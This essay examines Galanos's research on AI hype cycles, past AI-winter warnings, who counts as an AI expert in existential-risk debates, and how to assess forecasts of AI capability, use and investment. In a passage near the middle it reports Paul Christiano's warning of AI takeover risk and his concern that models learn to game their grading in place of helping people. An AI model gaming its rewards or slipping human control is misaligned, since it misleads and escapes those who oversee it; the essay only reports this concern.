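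Galanos's own work is also less free of cycles than the argument suggests. The thesis contains a table of three rounds of AI hype, with reasons for the "failure" of each. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Round | Years | Reasons for "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 1950–1980 | Academic discord, combinatorial explosion, overpromising, evaluation by non-specialists |
| International AI race | 1980–2010 | Parts that did not fit together, general expert systems that nobody could build, rebranding, dissatisfied users |
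| AI of the latter days | 2010–present | Vagueness of "AI", regulation, disputes over data and copyright, bias, saturation of applications |

Both completed rounds last thirty years, and the table already gives a reason for the failure of a round that hasn't ended. Galanos puts "failure" in quotation marks and admits some simplification. The causes also differ from round to round, which fits the view that history doesn't simply repeat. But elsewhere the thesis comes close to predicting new rounds of hype when it says they arrive after "a full generational cycle" of the people who used a term before.

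The interviews show one reason why disappointment recurs. "Dalia Virtualia" told Galanos about a colleague who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. She and others advised him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not work on children's voices. The reviewers in an internal competition would not approve the proposal unless he promised it. As long as funders reward promises like this, some projects will disappoint them.

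Galanos seems to accept this, and ends the 2023 paper with the novelist Yukio Mishima's remark that "sooner or later time must lead to disillusionment". But Galanos denies that disappointment comes at regular intervals. *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu* (Han, Gstrein and colleagues, 2025) argues that revolutionary technologies have consistently followed a recurring trajectory, and that AI shows similar dynamics. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because technologies can pass through similar stages at irregular intervals.

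### How past warnings turned out

Galanos notes that in 1984, 2008 and 2020 people expected a new winter. The 1984 warning partly came true. By 1989, the end of McDermott's five years, the Lisp machine market had crashed and Strategic Computing was shrinking, but funding for the field had not ended.

The next two warnings were false alarms. ImageNet came out the year after the 2008 warning, and AlexNet followed three years later. In March 2020 AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, published a discussion in which the computer scientist Michael Littman said he was "a little less worried" than before about a winter, and pointed out that people were now using AI on a large scale. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a boom followed. The current use that Littman pointed to proved a better guide than the memory of earlier winters.

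Warnings multiplied again in autumn 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) traces them to disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 and to an MIT study claiming that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI investments. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund then warned of a bubble. Nerlich reports that some observers asked whether the bubble was in the technology or only in the markets.

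The seasonal metaphor did little to settle whether an AI winter was coming. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, quotes a journalist who saw "a few autumnal signs" and a consultant who replied that it was "early spring."

Other warnings relied on financial arguments. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that technology companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to pay for the planned data centres, and would probably fall $800 billion short. Servaas Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025) predicted that the data-centre bubble "will pop".

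The boom was still running in June 2026, when a columnist in The Jakarta Post (2026) modelled ways it might end. In one scenario, investment falls by 4.5% and American shares fall by about 15%. In another, investment falls by 6% and the United States and Europe probably enter recession. Neither scenario comes close to halving investment.

By December 2026 no such winter had arrived. It is too early to call the 2025 warnings wrong, since McDermott's scenario allowed five years and Storm's case could take as long to test. But if a crash does come, it won't show that the seasonal metaphor can predict one. Bain's estimate depends on revenue and the cost of data centres, not on whether AI has had winters before.

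## What the argument implies for present forecasts of AI

Galanos does not appear to have published a date or a probability for advanced AI. Galanos's public CV, updated in September 2026, lists papers and talks on hype, expertise, journalism and higher education, and none is titled as a forecast. Any implication for forecasts made in 2026 is therefore inferred from the history, and Galanos might not accept it.

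Galanos's questions are mostly about the people who make forecasts. In the CV, Galanos pairs the sociology of expectations with a question about expertise, namely who is "entitled to speak about digital technologies". In the thesis, Galanos suggests considering together how people understand a technology, why they develop it, and how they convince others that it matters. For a forecast, this would mean asking who makes it, what that person knows, and what funding or regulation it helps to bring about.

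IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, shows both the use and the limits of these questions. Its lead researcher, Dave Ferrucci, later said that he had needed funding and had told IBM's executives he could do it in three to five years. "I kind of just guessed," he added. His need for funding explains why he made the forecast, but it was a poor guide to whether the forecast would come true, since Watson did win.

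People can also help fulfil their own forecasts. In 2014 Kevin Kelly, an editor at the technology magazine *Wired*, predicted that the next 10,000 start-ups would "take X and add AI". Galanos grants that Kelly foresaw how companies now apply AI, but adds that Kelly may have shaped that outcome because *Wired* was so influential.

### The 2019 article on AI as an existential threat

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied public warnings from 2014 to 2018 that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The best-known warnings came from people such as the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, whom Galanos calls "expanding experts" because they had undeniable expertise in other fields but "questionable" knowledge of AI. Galanos traces their statements from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds that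 AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts, and that researchers study the links between prominent commentators and the new institutes that study future risks.

According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), Elon Musk said in October 2014 that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Galanos notes in the thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about AI that far surpasses human ability, had ties to four institutes working on such risks. So fear of AI can attract funding just as promises can, although this doesn't make the fear unfounded.

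The evidence on policy is more mixed. Galanos found that prominent commentators had influenced the three official reports of October 2016. When the British Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry into AI and robotics, the chair quoted Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". But the MPs also heard from specialists at that session, including Stephen Muggleton of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and Nick Jennings of a Royal Society working group on machine learning, even if the final report made little use of their evidence.

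The influence did not last in Britain either. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* complained that the Lords might be missing the existential risk. Galanos counts the Lords' inquiry among those that consulted more specialists, so the change fits the 2019 argument quite well.

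The claim about expertise had weaknesses even for the years the article covers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, was one of Hawking's co-authors on a much-discussed 2014 warning. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by the end of the century, but thought it very difficult to say when.

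Galanos also distrusted Bostrom's evidence. The summary of a 2019 talk by Galanos, *AI hype and experts*, says that Bostrom's book rests on "suspicious data in terms of expertise". The data came from surveys of AI researchers, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had already criticised them and run his own survey. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that the book owed its impact to what it explained, which Etzioni had not addressed. If so, better survey data might change estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, but would not refute Bostrom's argument that such AI would be dangerous.

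### When specialists gave the warnings

By 2023 the warnings were also coming from within the field. In May of that year Geoffrey Hinton left Google and joined hundreds of others in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton helped to develop modern neural networks, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

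*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes that policymakers have often deferred to a community of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers, whereas in 2019 Galanos complained of almost the opposite.

In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* (2024), Galanos adapts the argument, still saying that Hawking and Musk had little or no knowledge of AI programming but treating Hinton differently. Researchers in symbolic AI remembered the winters and often criticised talk of existential risk, and they dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. Once neural networks succeeded, Hinton went back to the name "AI" and became a prominent commentator on the risks. Galanos thinks this helped make neural networks synonymous with AI, and that the change played a crucial role in shaping the European Union's AI Act, which regulates systems according to risk.

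This may explain why people listened to Hinton, but it differs from Galanos's objection to Hawking. Hinton knows how neural networks work, so a critic has to answer his arguments.

The same is true of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and Christiano fears that models are learning to get those scores by gaming the grading rather than by helping people. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it.

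Specialists still disagree enormously about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who thinks it is effectively zero. The paper's survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. The paper suggests that a lack of knowledge may explain this, but people who already worry are also more likely to study the subject.

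A narrower version of the objection in Galanos's 2019 article survives. Fame in another field is not evidence about AI, and governments should consult people who build it. The second point now has some support. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. AI experts did better than both the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. But the leaders of AI companies, who had the most to gain from hype, were only slightly too optimistic, so ignoring them because of their interests would have meant discarding useful forecasts.

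### Hype as a form of capital

Galanos's recent work is less about whether a speaker is qualified than about what hype does. *Eleven Theses on Technological Hype as Capital* (2025) describes hype as a kind of currency in a market for innovation that depends heavily on speculation. A hypothetical start-up founder, for example, predicts a breakthrough and raises money on the prediction. The founder uses the money to hire well-known researchers, whose names make the next prediction more credible, and so in effect invests the first round of hype to produce a second.

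In the working paper *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (2026), Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and nineteen others argue that hype is "not mere exaggeration or distortion" but a "structuring condition", bound up with funding, legitimacy and power. They say it influences which futures people consider possible and worth paying for, often crowding out alternatives. It seems to follow that even an accurate forecast could have the effects of hype, if it drew so much money to one approach that funders neglected the others. Showing that a forecast attracts money would then not show that it is false.

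In September 2026 Galanos gave a talk in Oslo whose title defines hype as "Exponential Expectations x Expanding Expertise". The second term goes back to the 2019 article. If the multiplication sign is meant literally, hype needs both factors, so an extravagant prediction would not produce hype without prominent people to repeat it. The formula can't be used to calculate anything, because neither factor has a unit, and it leaves out whether the expectation is correct.

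Earlier that month Galanos helped to convene a roundtable in Krakow. In its announcement, *Hype Studies, meet STS; STS, meet Hype Studies*, Galanos, Pollock and colleagues ask how promises about technology are "distributed, validated, and consumed". Validation matters most to a forecaster, and it depends on being clear about what the forecast predicts.

### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of AI may be about what the systems can do, how much people benefit from using them, or how much money investors put in. Galanos does not make this distinction, but it fits the history, in which techniques, products and budgets often changed independently.

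Capability is the easiest of these to test. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count models had reached 94% by September.

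In a 2025 talk, Galanos warned of "novelty traps", in which an apparent innovation owes more to language and hype than to a technical breakthrough. A company can call an old program "AI" without changing it, for example. But progress on mathematics problems is hard to dismiss as hype, because renaming a program doesn't make it any better at solving them.

Researchers' past overpromising can seem like a reason to discount today's forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this idea for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*. Some early researchers were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start designing better machines in 1978, and later moved a similar forecast to around 1994.

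But the record does not show researchers repeatedly making the same mistake. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems. Some of the most embarrassing early predictions may also never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

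A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field believed. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, which was wrong. The largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than fifty years, which meant after 2022. Their guess, made just before the first AI winter, now looks sensible.

Sceptics who are right about one decade could still be wrong about the next. In the 1980s Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores correctly predicted that Japan's Fifth Generation project would miss its grandest goals but produce useful spin-offs. They also predicted that the ambition to build truly intelligent computers would not be a major factor in technology in the long run, but forty years later it is one.

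Someone who discounts a present forecast because of Simon's mistake is assuming that today's forecasters make the same error for the same reason. That might be a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing else about AI, but there are now test results and dated forecasts to check, and Todd's scoring shows that most of the recent errors were underestimates. That eighteen-month record doesn't justify raising every forecast, though. FrontierMath scores, for example, are good evidence about mathematics, but Christiano's warning also depends on what models will try to do and whether people can stop them.

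### Forecasts of use and of investment

More capable systems do not automatically produce more useful results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study in which Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps.

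Use looks different when measured by sales. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers can pay for a tool long before its effects appear in their output, so a forecast of "adoption" could be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

Investment is even harder to predict. In the thesis, Galanos cites a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey, which found forecasts for the AI market in 2025 ranging from $644 million to $126 billion, a nearly 200-fold difference. Galanos also noticed that market researchers' graphs of soaring revenue looked much like futurists' graphs of machine intelligence overtaking people. The resemblance makes it easy to treat one as evidence for the other. The Jakarta Post columnist's scenarios of June 2026 were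 forecasts about money, and a fall in investment as large as the one in those scenarios would be little evidence of what AI can do.

Fast progress can even cause investment to fall. Suppose a company borrows money to build a data centre, expecting customers to pay $10 billion a year for the work its models do. Researchers then find a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, and competition cuts the price to a tenth as well. If customers respond by buying five times as much work, the company earns only $5 billion. Its models are cheaper and more widely used than planned, but it may be unable to repay its lenders, and other investors may cancel their own data centres. If customers bought twenty times as much, the company would earn $20 billion instead. The outcome depends on how much more AI people buy when the price falls, which a mathematics benchmark cannot measure.

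A large fall in investment would probably slow further progress, because developers need expensive computers to train new models. But existing models would still work, and companies could keep running them as long as the revenue covered the cost.
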